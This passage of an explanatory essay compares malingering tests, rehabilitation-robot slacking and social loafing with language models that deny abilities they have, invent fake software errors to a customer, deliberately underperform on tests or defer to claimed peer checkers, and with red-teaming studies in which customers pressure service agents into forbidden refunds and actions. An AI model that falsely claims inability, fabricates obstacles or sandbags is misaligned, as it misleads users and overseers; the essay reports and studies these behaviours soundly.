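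Universal help looks better if the budget can grow. It removes any gain from hiding a television, and a bad prediction or a long queue can't exclude anyone. In the Indonesian experiment, about 39% of the poorest households did not apply for a benefit worth far more than the trip, even after meetings meant to encourage them. A universal payment could reach these families if it required no application, although the government would still have to identify them and pay each person only once.

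Giving every household the full $130 would have required about 27 times as much money. A government could recover some of it by taxing richer households, but it would still have to find out who was rich, and people would have a reason to hide income from the tax office instead of the aid office. The case for universal help is therefore stronger in countries that can already tax income reliably than in those that have to estimate it from assets such as roofs and motorbikes.

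Haushofer et al. (2022) questioned the assumption behind both arguments, that the poorest should come first, in a study of a charity's cash transfers in Kenya. They used machine learning to predict how poor people were and how much they would gain from the money. Choosing recipients by poverty alone was generally not the best way to improve welfare, even for a helper that cared a great deal about the poor. Some of the poorest may lack the skills or circumstances to make full use of a grant. A helper that also considered expected gains would still have to guard against gaming, because applicants would have a reason to exaggerate how much they could do with the money.

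## Telling "cannot" from "will not" in people and language models

An aid official can search a home for a hidden motorbike, but a clinician who wants to check a patient's memory has to ask the patient to use it. A patient who hopes for a disability payment can fail on purpose, like the capable partner in the meal test. Clinicians have therefore developed tests on which deliberate failure tends to look different from real inability.

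### Scoring worse than a guesser

In a *forced-choice test*, the patient must pick one of two answers to every question and guess if unsure. Someone who remembers nothing should still get about half right. A score far below half suggests the patient recognises the right answers and avoids them.

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. In more than ten trials, Tsuji showed the suspect two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time. The chance of guessing wrong ten times in a row is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

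Guessing cannot explain that figure, but some honest mistakes could. Someone who believed that more coins always meant more money would also be wrong every time if the set with more coins was always worth less.

On a longer test, a feigner can get some answers right and still score suspiciously low. With 50 questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average. The chance of getting *k* or fewer right is

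[C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, *k*)] / 2^50

where C(50, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* answers are right. For 17 or fewer, this comes to about 1.6%. It is 3.2% for 18 or fewer and 5.9% for 19 or fewer, so under the usual 5% standard, a score of 18 or less is significantly below chance.

Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for a 20% standard when testing people who claim social security. On 50 questions, that would raise the limit to 21. It would catch more feigners, but also about 16% of people who really were guessing.

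### Easy tests that look hard

Many feigners never score that low, because they suspect that too many wrong answers would look deliberate. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) summarises laboratory studies in which volunteers pretended to be impaired. About 40% avoided the right answers, while 45–50% gave a mixture of right and wrong ones.

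Clinicians catch more feigners with *performance validity tests*, which look demanding but are easy even for most people with real impairments. Feigners have to guess how badly an impaired person would do, and they often score too low. In the Test of Memory Malingering, for example, patients see 50 drawings and are then shown pairs of drawings, from which they pick the one they saw before. Patients fail if they recognise fewer than 45, so a score of 40 is suspicious even though it is far above chance.

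Orthey and colleagues describe an older case in which a patient had to remember a five-digit number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds and then pick it out from two options. The longer delays looked harder but made no real difference, and a five-year-old did better than chance at all three. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after the longer delays.

*Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) found the same pattern in a much larger group of 1,032 people assessed for alleged brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. On two of the three tests compared, people scored below chance more often on the sections that looked harder.

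Orthey and colleagues varied how hard a test looked to try to catch feigners whose total scores seemed normal. They asked students to fake red-green colour blindness and pick the green square in each of 100 pairs. For 36 of the students, they made some pairs fainter than others. Faintness shouldn't affect the answers of someone who can't tell the colours apart, but 28% of these students gave answers that varied significantly with it, compared with 5% of simulated guessers.

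A test's *sensitivity* is the share of feigners it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of genuine patients it clears. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites averages from an earlier review of well-studied validity tests. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the Test of Memory Malingering* (Martin, Schroeder and colleagues, 2019) combines 60 articles on that test. *Replicating a Meta-Analysis* examines another test, the Word Choice Test, in 252 patients.

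| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-chance scores, laboratory studies | 40–60% | about 95% | Orthey and colleagues |
| Well-studied validity tests, average | 69% | 90% | Roor and colleagues |
| Test of Memory Malingering, usual cutoff | 46–56% | 96–98% | Martin and colleagues |
| Same test, failing anyone below 49 | 59–70% | 91–97% | Martin and colleagues |
| Word Choice Test, failing anyone at 45 or below | 39–50% | 91–98% | *Replicating a Meta-Analysis* |

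Outside the laboratory, nobody knows for certain who is feigning, so researchers often decide by using other validity tests. The clinical figures therefore partly measure how well the tests agree with one another. They also don't apply to everyone. Martin and colleagues found that the usual cutoffs wrongly flag too many people with dementia.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of them are feigning.

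| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feigning | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not feigning | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 160 flagged patients, or 44%, are feigning. The test wrongly flags just one genuine patient in ten, but there are nine times as many genuine patients as feigners.

Real clinics seem to be in a similar position. Roor and colleagues combined 47 studies of 6,484 patients in ordinary clinical care and found that 16% failed a validity test, the same share as in this example. They assumed that 16% of patients had therefore performed invalidly, and calculated that a failed test would be right 57% of the time. But if the test wrongly flags 10% of genuine patients, a 16% failure rate implies that only about 10% of patients performed invalidly, which brings the figure back to 44%.

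The failure rate was 10% in the four studies that excluded patients who stood to gain from looking impaired. A test with 90% specificity would produce that rate even if none of the patients were feigning. Failure rates also depend on the setting. About a third of patients with functional seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but have a different cause, failed in the clinical studies. The research study *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures* found average failure rates of only 2–8% for patients and comparison groups.

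Even a correct flag doesn't prove intent. Yogarajah, Teodoro and Agrawal (2026) explain in *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* that pain, fatigue, distress and poor attention can cause failures, and that no test can identify deliberately produced symptoms with confidence.

A helper that refused everyone flagged would turn away 90 genuine patients to stop 70 feigners. That makes sense only if wrongly refusing a patient does less than 78% as much harm as helping a feigner. The helper would do better to use the flag to choose whom to examine more closely, much as the verification rules for allocation select people with high claims for checking. A flag also means that the patient's other test scores may be unreliable, so the helper still doesn't know how impaired the patient is.

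Roor and colleagues recommend several independent tests. If the 1,000 patients took two such tests, 49 feigners and 9 genuine patients would fail both, so 84% of those who failed both would be feigning. In practice this share would be lower, because a patient who fails one test through exhaustion may fail the next for the same reason. Requiring two failures would also miss 51 of the 100 feigners.

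The helper can also compare what patients say they can do with what they do over time. Yogarajah and colleagues give the example of someone who claims to be unable to walk but appears on video playing football. Smaller discrepancies prove little. In one study they cite, people wore devices that measured their tremor and also recorded it in diaries. Those with functional tremor overestimated its duration by 65%, and those with other kinds of tremor by 28%.

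A passed test is informative too. In the example, it lowers the chance of feigning from 10% to 3.6% (30 out of 840). Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues argue in *Experts' failure to consider the negative predictive power of symptom validity tests* that a pass should reduce suspicion, but that experts neglect this.

### Models that deny an ability

Language models sometimes say they cannot do things that they can do. The model is usually the helper in such cases, so the claim lets it avoid a task rather than get help. But if the model shares a job with another agent, that agent may end up doing the work.

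In *Won't vs. Can't* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked one of the company's own models, Claude 3 Sonnet, whether, leaving morality aside, it was "physically" able to draw various things using text characters. It answered yes for a cat, a mango and two friends, but for a bomb, death and one person bullying another, it replied that it had no ability to draw at all.

The researchers compared pleasant subjects with unpleasant ones, and in about three-quarters of the pairs the answer switched from "can" to "can't". No pair switched the other way. These results don't show how often models make such denials in ordinary use, because the researchers chose both the pairs and the wording. They suspected that the word "physically" might have made the model less sure of its abilities. A later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not deny that it could draw.

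Anthropic reports a less clear-cut example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for "delicious fish", the model listed projects. When asked to search for "rotten fish", it replied that it couldn't. This reply was accurate because the model had no internet access, which also made the earlier list misleading. The inconsistency still suggests that the subject of the search affected what the model claimed it could do.

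"I can't" is also a standard way to refuse, which is one reason not to infer a motive from it. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes guidelines from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under which a refusal should consist of a brief apology and a statement of inability. A model that learns this phrase may use it when the real obstacle is a rule. This can't fully explain the drawing test, where the model was asked explicitly about its ability and denied being able to draw anything, but the habit of refusing this way could have spread to questions about ability. Anthropic makes no strong claim about the cause.

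Language models often say they cannot do something. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found such statements in 138 of 450 conversations (30.7%). Many were probably true, but the reasons the models gave were not always correct. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that tended to cite a lack of access to internal documents when a user asked it to criticise its provider. This evidence is weak because the study was qualitative and covered only one model.

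### Agents that invent a fault

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied a more elaborate kind of false claim. They became interested after testing a banking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user threatened that its connection would "die", the agent answered three messages with what looked like software errors. It worked normally again when the user offered to enter a password.

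Rodríguez and colleagues report that the system had no such errors and conclude that the agent was faking a crash. But the messages have the format that a widely used Python library prints when repeated attempts really fail, and the researchers mention that content filters blocked some of their experimental prompts. A real fault therefore remains a plausible explanation. The apparent crash did not recur in their controlled tests.

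In those tests, GPT-4o played a bank employee who had to help customers but couldn't open the records they wanted. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers made honest answers harder to give, one step at a time. They removed the account data, told the agent to stay in character, blocked explanations based on bank policy and finally forbade it to take back earlier statements.

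| Pressure level | Turns | Turns with an invented obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 (honest answers available) | 360 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 (no data, must stay in character), long sessions | 240 | 14 (6%) |
| 7 (all honest answers blocked), long sessions | 240 | 71 (30%) |

The agent invented obstacles in six of the eight 60-turn sessions. In one case, its instructions mentioned only a screen that was still loading, but it told the customer that a hand-off between the customer records and a "billing module" was delayed. The count of zero at level 4 is slightly too low, because the researchers left out the "audit restrictions" that the agent cited, which its instructions didn't mention.

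Rodríguez and colleagues encouraged the inventions they call spontaneous. Their instructions allowed the agent to give plausible explanations from level 2 and added hints about such strategies at level 3. At level 7, the agent also saw examples and fragments of error messages. Encouragement alone wasn't enough, since the agent invented nothing at levels 2 and 3, where it could still answer honestly.

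A comparison between roles supports the same conclusion. At level 5, agents in four of five bank departments invented faults. The exception was a compliance officer, whose formal role allowed it to say that it wasn't authorised to comment. A company can apply this by letting its agents say that a rule prevents them from helping.

To test whether the agent invented excuses only because it lacked information, the researchers inserted the correct account balance partway through six conversations. The agent used the balance when it had not invented anything, used it only partly after one invented excuse, and ignored it in the four conversations with two or more. This suggests that missing information was not the only cause, but each condition had only one trial. Language models also tend to continue a story consistently, which could produce the same result without any aim to deceive.

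The study shows that GPT-4o can produce convenient falsehoods when its instructions rule out honest answers. It can't establish that the model intended to mislead anyone, and Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that strategic and coincidental falsehoods are hard to tell apart without evidence about a model's internal workings. They tested only one model, from 2024.

### Which signs carry over

A person or model guessing among ten options gets about 10% right, so a much lower score suggests that something is steering the answers away from the correct ones. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on 500 questions in each of four subjects. When instructed to underperform, none scored significantly below chance in any subject. Two mostly ignored the instruction. The third often picked the options labelled E and F, whether or not they were right.

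Two of the models did score far below 10% in most subjects, and as low as 2.4%, when Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer. They could therefore avoid correct answers, but didn't when told to do badly. As with people, a score above chance doesn't prove honest effort. Scoring below chance is even weaker evidence of motive in a model than in a patient, because the model may just be following an instruction.

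An unusual pattern of wrong answers can also be a sign of faking. In *Computerized Analysis of Verbal Fluency*, people faking an impairment produced few words but didn't slow down the way other low scorers did. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, found that the model that preferred E and F still preferred those positions when the options were reordered. It got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was E and 4% when it was A. We don't know how often honest models would show a similar pattern.

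No known method reliably detects deliberate underperformance across models and situations. Some methods require access to a model's internal workings, and others have failed when tested on models trained to underperform.

Clinical cutoffs don't carry over to language models, because they depend on how people with real impairments score. A model may solve advanced problems and still fail tasks that nearly everyone finds easy, so its failure on an easy item is less suspicious than a person's would be. The base-rate calculation works for any group, but nobody knows what share of models' failures are deliberate. Testing many copies of one model wouldn't provide that figure, since they share the same training and may fail for the same reason.

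Motives are harder to test in models than in people. Researchers can compare patients who have a compensation claim with patients who don't, but they usually have to describe a model's incentive in its instructions, which makes it hard to distinguish a motive from obedience. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI, discusses a study that told a model to give wrong answers whenever correct ones might be dangerous. In another study, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model then did worse and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. That is better evidence of a strategy, but the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat.

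A confession is also weaker evidence from a model than from a person. According to Yogarajah and colleagues, only an admission or a major gap between what a person claims and what they can do establishes for certain that the person is feigning. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 questions about deliberate underperformance to models that had not been trained to do it. One model falsely confessed on 3 questions, another on 6, and three others on none.

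Repeated testing is easier with models than with patients, who remember earlier tests and get tired. A researcher can give fresh copies of a model the same question hundreds of times, changing one word at a time, as Anthropic did in its comparisons. If the model draws a cat with text characters, that proves it can draw with them, even if it says it can't when asked for a bomb. The cat doesn't show why the model denied the ability, but a user who only needs the drawing may not need to know.

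Companies can also check an agent's claims against their own records. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest using a second model for this, which could flag an agent that blames a billing fault when the system log shows that the request succeeded. They have not yet tested this.

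## Experiments on partners who stop trying

Some of the clearest evidence of people withdrawing effort comes from rehabilitation robots, which support an arm or leg while patients practise moving after a stroke or another injury. The robot is the helper and the patient is the partner. The robot's sensors measure how hard the patient pushes, whereas a clinician giving a memory test can only infer effort from the answers.

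Engineers call the problem *slacking*. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small. A patient who slacks isn't lying and may not notice it. But patients recover movement by making an effort, so a robot that does the work for them can slow their recovery.

### How a robot takes over

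Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, modelled how people and robots share the work of walking. In their model, a person keeps part of the force they used on the last step and adds a correction for the last error. In simplified form, the robot does the same:

next force = (fraction kept) × (last force) + *g* × (last error)

Suppose *g* is the same for both, the person keeps a fraction *h*, and the robot keeps a fraction *r*. Once the walking settles into a steady pattern, each side's correction exactly replaces the force it lets go:

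(1 − *h*) × (person's force) = *g* × (error) = (1 − *r*) × (robot's force)

The robot's share of their combined force is therefore

(1 − *h*) / [(1 − *h*) + (1 − *r*)]

In earlier experiments, healthy walkers kept an average of 0.76 of their force at each step and let go of the other 24%. A robot that keeps 0.90 lets go of only 10%, so it does 0.24/0.34, or about 71%, of the work. If it keeps 0.5, it does 0.24/0.74, or about 32%. The robot with *r* = 0.90 does most of the work because it lets go more slowly, not because either side decides to hand work over.

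People vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.21 around the average of 0.76. The table shows the robot's share for an average person and for people one standard deviation above and below that average.

| Robot keeps | Person keeps 0.55 | Person keeps 0.76 | Person keeps 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 43% | 29% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 47% | 32% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 71% | 23% |

Emken and colleagues tested their model on ten healthy people by temporarily impairing their walking. As each person walked on a treadmill, a robot pushed the left leg upward with a peak force of about 6% of body weight, which made them step too high. The robot could also help by cancelling some or all of this push.

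Without help, people took tens of steps to learn to counteract the push. When the push stopped without warning, their legs kept compensating for a while. The size of this after-effect shows how much someone has learned to do unaided.

The researchers designed the robot to minimise

½(error)² + ½*λ*(robot's force)²

where *λ* sets how strongly the robot avoids using force. The best fraction for it to keep is then

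*r* = *h* / (1 + *λK*²)

where *K* is the stiffness of the leg. Since *λ* is positive, the robot always lets go faster than the person. With *λ* = 0.1 and an average stiffness of 3 newtons per centimetre, *r* is 0.76/1.9 = 0.40. The same figures give a correction gain of 0.78 for the robot and 0.80 for the person, so it is reasonable to treat the two as equal.

With this robot's help, people made much smaller errors at first, and the help decreased as they learned. The help never reached zero, partly because the robot kept reacting to the normal variation between steps. The researchers then programmed the robot to ignore errors within three standard deviations of the person's usual step height. With this change, the help faded out for all ten people, and their after-effects did not differ significantly from those after practice without help.

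The researchers also tested four of the ten people with *r* set to 0.90. The robot eventually cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push. In the last case, it was pushing down harder than the impairment pushed up. After-effects were significantly smaller than after practice without help, so these people had learned less, even though the robot had kept their early errors small.

The simple model predicts the direction of this result but not its size. The robot cancelled about 92% of the impairment on average, whereas the model predicted that it would supply 71% of the combined force from person and robot. These percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The simple model also leaves out a term in the real controller that anticipated the impairment.

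Emken and colleagues stress that their task is not rehabilitation. Healthy people adapt to a push within minutes, while recovery from a stroke takes months and may work differently.

### Slacking in stroke patients

Attention also affects how much patients contribute. *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* (Secoli, Milot and colleagues, 2011) analysed 13 stroke patients who used their weak left arm to follow a dot across a screen. The patients held up about half the weight of the arm and a robot held up the rest. When they also had to watch for symbols and click a mouse, the patients' share fell to about a quarter and their vertical error doubled.

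The researchers then added a beep that repeated faster as the error grew. Effort and accuracy returned almost to their earlier levels, and patients still responded correctly to about as many symbols (63%, compared with 65% without the beep). The beep also increased effort when there was no distraction, so the patients could have done more from the start with better feedback.

Distraction had no significant effect on the robot's support for 13 healthy people or for 5 stroke patients who used their good arm, but these people had received almost no support to begin with. All the tasks involved the robot, so the experiment can't show how much effort distracted patients would have made without help.

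Leconte and Ronsse (2016), in *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, reported no slacking in two stroke patients who drew circles with a robot's handle. Each patient did ten 40-second trials, and the robot helped in half of them. If the patients had left more of the work to the robot, its help would have increased over time, but it did not.

This is weak evidence that the design prevents slacking. Each patient received only 200 seconds of help, nearly all of it to make the movement smoother, which on average did none of the physical work. Help with the movement's speed and size, which could have replaced the patient's own effort, hardly ever switched on.

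Many robots help more as the error grows, so if a patient slacks, the robot makes up for it and the movement still looks good. A newer approach has the robot track effort separately from error. In *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy…*, Kim, Moon and Choi (2026) gave their controller one setting for how much of the robot's force to apply and another for how much the patient's own force moves the arm.

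Kim and colleagues compared the new controller with two older ones by feeding all three the same artificial record of a person's force, which dropped to 45% of the normal level for ten seconds. The new controller put the person's share of the total force at 0.282, while the older ones put it at 0.595 and 0.535. They take the lower figure as a sign that the new controller registers slacking instead of hiding it.

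But the calculation multiplies the person's force by the controller's own setting, so the controller can lower the figure by giving that force less weight. The test used one healthy participant and an artificial drop in effort, so it doesn't show whether patients would try harder.

The effect of slacking on recovery is also uncertain. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot that did not actively address slacking, and the other used a robot that moved patients' wrists while the patients stayed passive. Secoli and colleagues mention other possible explanations for poor results with walking robots, such as movements that vary too little.

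Most trials of robot therapy have found small benefits. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (Balasubramanian, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 90 trials with about 2,500 people. The therapy improved scores on a standard scale of arm impairment by about 2 points, but this did not carry over to tasks such as lifting and carrying objects. Help does not always reduce patients' effort. Reinkensmeyer argues that it can motivate them by letting them succeed at a movement they could not complete alone.

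### People working beside an AI

Psychologists have studied a similar problem called *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort when working with others than when working alone. In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies of it and found the effect across many kinds of task. People loafed less when others could evaluate their individual work, and when they expected their co-workers to do badly.

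The second finding suggests that people might try less when working with a more capable AI. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some received AI recommendations, and Dell'Acqua randomly varied their quality.

Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the weaker one, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab. They also spent less time and effort on the applications. Harvard D3 reports that recruiters with the weaker AI were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that experienced recruiters benefited from the weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the better AI.

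A better AI can lead to worse decisions if the recruiter using it stops checking its work. Suppose the weaker AI is right 75% of the time and an attentive recruiter catches half of its mistakes without adding any. Together they are right 87.5% of the time. If the better AI is right 85% of the time and the recruiter stops checking, they are right only 85% of the time. The better AI improves the outcome only if the recruiter still catches more than a sixth of its mistakes.

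In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) studied a task in which the AI could both give advice and do the work. They randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as possible for a think tank's report. Both partners could write text, choose images and send messages, but only humans could submit an ad. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was an AI.

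| Compared with people in human pairs | People paired with an AI |
|---|---|
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Work delegated to the partner | 17% more |
| Messages sent | 56% more |
| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Text quality (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.32 higher |
| Image quality (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.14 lower |

The rise in messages suggests that people edited less because they switched from writing to giving instructions, not because they were loafing, though neither figure measures total effort. The totals imply about 5.8 ads for each person with an AI and 3.9 for each person with a human partner, so a human pair still made more ads than one person with an AI. The experiment didn't include people working alone.

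When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, the two kinds of team's ads performed about equally well overall. But the ads made with an AI were more alike, and people who delegated more tended to produce text that was better but less varied. The experiment took place in October 2024, and people might delegate more to today's stronger agents.

Other evidence suggests that people often do more than copy an AI's answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people's scores rose by 16–24 percentage points on average when they worked with an AI. They improved even when the AI was weaker than a typical person, and on questions that it couldn't solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI gave one-way advice, people gained nothing on questions that the AI got wrong. Conversation may therefore keep people more involved than one-way advice, but other differences between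 the datasets could also explain the different results.

The layout of a discussion may matter too. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), people discussed topics with an AI whose prominence on the screen varied. Those with stronger preferences reported less loafing in a "roundtable" layout than in two alternatives. The overall effect was barely significant, people with more flexible preferences showed no difference, and the study relied on self-reported effort.

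### Feeling responsible

People may feel more responsible when they work with an AI, so we might expect them to work harder. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with a total of 1,801 people. The studies described a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but didn't make clear which member had caused it.

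In the first study, 302 people imagined they were on the team and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. They gave themselves an average of 47.8 when their teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a person. The gap was 9–14 points in the other studies, some of which asked people to judge another employee instead of themselves. The researchers attribute the gap to the AI's perceived lack of autonomy, since people who think an AI only follows instructions hold the human responsible for the decision.

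This doesn't contradict the recruiter experiment, because accepting blame after a mistake is different from working hard to prevent one. Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants about imagined cases and did not measure effort. A recruiter could accept full responsibility for a bad choice and still have spent too little time on the résumé.

### Do language models loaf?

Language models increasingly work in groups, so one model could also leave work to others. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) report "cognitive loafing" in two of the three models they tested across 22,500 trials. Each model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a long list of log entries. The prompt always included a wrong code, presented as an unverified guess.

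In some trials, Shehata and Li also told the model that other models would check the answer and correct any errors. When they named two or more checkers, they said the checkers had already agreed on the wrong code. They counted a trial as loafing if the model adopted that code.

The table shows how often each model was right. The ranges cover three kinds of background text from existing AI tests.

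| Model | No checkers | One checker, no stated opinion | Two checkers said to agree | Five checkers said to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98–100% | 25–97% | 9–43% | 8–53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87–100% | 83–100% | 59–83% | 76–95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52–100% | 51–100% | 50–100% | 51–100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong code, while GPT-5.4 adopted it in 46–74% of trials with two checkers. This looks more like conformity than loafing. A single checker with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. Most of the loss in accuracy came when the prompt claimed that the checkers agreed on a wrong answer.

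The models' written reasoning also suggests that lack of effort didn't explain every wrong answer. With software reports as background and two checkers, GPT-5.4 was right in only 23% of trials, but its reasoning scored an average of 3.4 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts. It had often done much of the work before giving a wrong answer.

The ninth combination is closer to loafing. With conversations as background, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt mentioned one checker, but it adopted the wrong code in only 7% of trials. In about two-thirds of trials, it answered with neither code. It may have left the task to the checker, but the pattern appeared in only one combination, and the study did not measure how much computation the model used.

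The checkers existed only as statements in the prompt. Shehata and Li argue that this is a fair substitute for real peers, because a model would also receive their messages as text. The method lets them vary the claimed agreement without changing the other evidence, so it can show whether a claim about peers changes a model's answer.

It can't show whether a model does less when others do more, because these peers did no work. Testing that would require a job that several working agents could divide and a record of what each one did. Researchers could then make one agent more capable and see whether the others contributed less.

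### When doing less makes sense

People often get help so that they can do less, and a person who lets an AI draft an advertisement isn't necessarily exploiting anyone. To distinguish sensible delegation from harmful withdrawal of effort, it helps to ask whether the combined result gets worse and whether the partner becomes less able to do the work alone later.

The recruiters with the better AI fail the first test, because they made less accurate decisions than recruiters with the weaker one. The partner who idles in the meals example also fails, since nobody makes the meals it could have made. The people who made advertisements mostly pass, because they produced more per person and wrote better text, though their images were slightly worse.

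The walkers whose robot kept 90% of its force fail the second test because they learned less about walking without the robot, even though it controlled their steps well. Measuring only the quality of their assisted steps would not have shown this. Ju and Aral did not test whether people wrote worse advertisements on their own afterwards, so the long-term effect of that delegation is unknown.

The importance of the second test depends on what the partner will need to do. Patients have to walk without the robot, and a recruiter has to recognise when the AI is wrong, but someone who will never make another advertisement loses little by not learning how. The burden on the helper also matters, because a partner can pass both tests and still impose on a helper that would rather spend its time on someone else.

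### Fading help, first attempts and visible effort

Gradually reducing help directly protects the partner's ability to work alone. Once errors stay small, Emken and colleagues' robot multiplies its force by *r* at each step. At *r* = 0.40, only 1% of the force remains after five steps, while at *r* = 0.90 it takes 44 steps to reach that level. The researchers warn that people may learn more slowly this way because they meet the full difficulty only gradually. If large errors are safe, temporarily making them larger can speed up learning.

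Because help fades only when errors are small, a partner who wanted to keep it could also exploit the rule by making large errors on purpose. This differs from slacking, in which patients let the robot keep the error small. Fading the help on a fixed schedule would remove the reward for deliberate errors, but it would also withdraw help from patients who still needed it.

A helper can also require a first attempt. Some rehabilitation robots wait for electrical activity in the patient's muscles before they help. This guarantees some effort, but a patient could do just enough to start the robot and then let it finish. For mental work, the helper can ask for an answer before showing its own. In the experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people answered first and could revise their answers after seeing an AI's advice.

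All the participants had to answer first, so the experiment can't show whether this requirement increased effort. Their own answers were right only about 25% of the time, on a task designed so that extra effort would make little difference. Requiring a first attempt is more useful when effort matters and the helper doesn't give more help for a worse answer. If worse answers do get more help, partners have the same incentive as in the meal test, where capable partners gained by scoring zero.

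More evidence supports making each person's contribution visible, at least in human groups. Besides Karau and Williams's findings, *The impact of social loafing on college students’ classroom silence* cites experiments with creative tasks in which challenging goals and individual evaluation reduced loafing. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar in 1,482 sessions with simulated teams, including simulated people. Adding members could make a team perform worse when nothing coordinated their work. Teams did better with a shared memory and a rule that a designated member had to approve certain actions, which also clarified responsibilities. The researchers introduced both changes together, so the benefit may not have come from visibility.

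Being watched can also make people refuse good help. In the experiment on AI advice, concern about how they would look made participants 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow recommendations that they knew were 85% accurate. They gave their own answers instead, which were right about 25% of the time. If both rates held in the cases where they rejected the advice, overall accuracy would fall by 4.5% × (85 − 25), or about 2.7 percentage points. Response times did not change significantly, so participants do not seem to have tried any harder.

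The beep in the stroke experiment avoided this problem because it alerted patients to their own errors without exposing them to someone else's judgement. It also measured something that mattered for the task. By contrast, a manager who counted edits in the advertising experiment would have concluded that people with an AI were doing far less, and might have told them to resume rewriting text that was already better than what human pairs produced.

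## Controlled tests of language-model helpers and claimants

Many companies now use language models as customer-service agents that grant or refuse refunds. Unlike a robot that supports a patient's arm, such an agent has to decide whether the person deserves help. It has rules to follow, and some customers gain if it breaks them.

### Customers who ask for too much

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models with 100 messages from customers who wanted something they weren't entitled to, such as a refund, a free upgrade or private data. The messages covered ten kinds of service. Two models scored each reply from 0 to 5, and Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a success for the customer. The table gives the success rates for eight of the services.

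| Service | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| Airline | 56% |
| Hotel | 28% |
| Bank, car dealer, shopping hotline | 13–17% |
| Housing, healthcare, second-hand marketplace | 2–6% |

After adjustment for the type of service and the judge, customers succeeded 26.5% of the time with DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% with GPT-5, 14% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% with GPT-4o and 6.5% with Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models weren't necessarily stricter, since customers succeeded more often with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, an older model from the same company.

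These customers received only promises, because the models had no tools for paying refunds. A reply scored 4 if the model agreed to a request but added that it lacked the access to carry it out. Each service also had its own messages, so the airline's customers may have made more persuasive requests. Most of the messages tried to override the model's instructions instead of pleading need, so the test measures how well models keep to rules, not how well they judge hardship.

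In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), IBM researchers gave agents working tools, such as one for cancelling flights. A language model played a customer who wanted the agent to take a specific forbidden action, in conversations of up to 30 turns. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the agent took that action. The table shows the results for 20 airline tasks, each tried four times, with GPT-4o as both customer and agent.

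| Customer's approach | Successful tries | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 42.5% | 60% |
| Emotional appeals | 50% | 65% |
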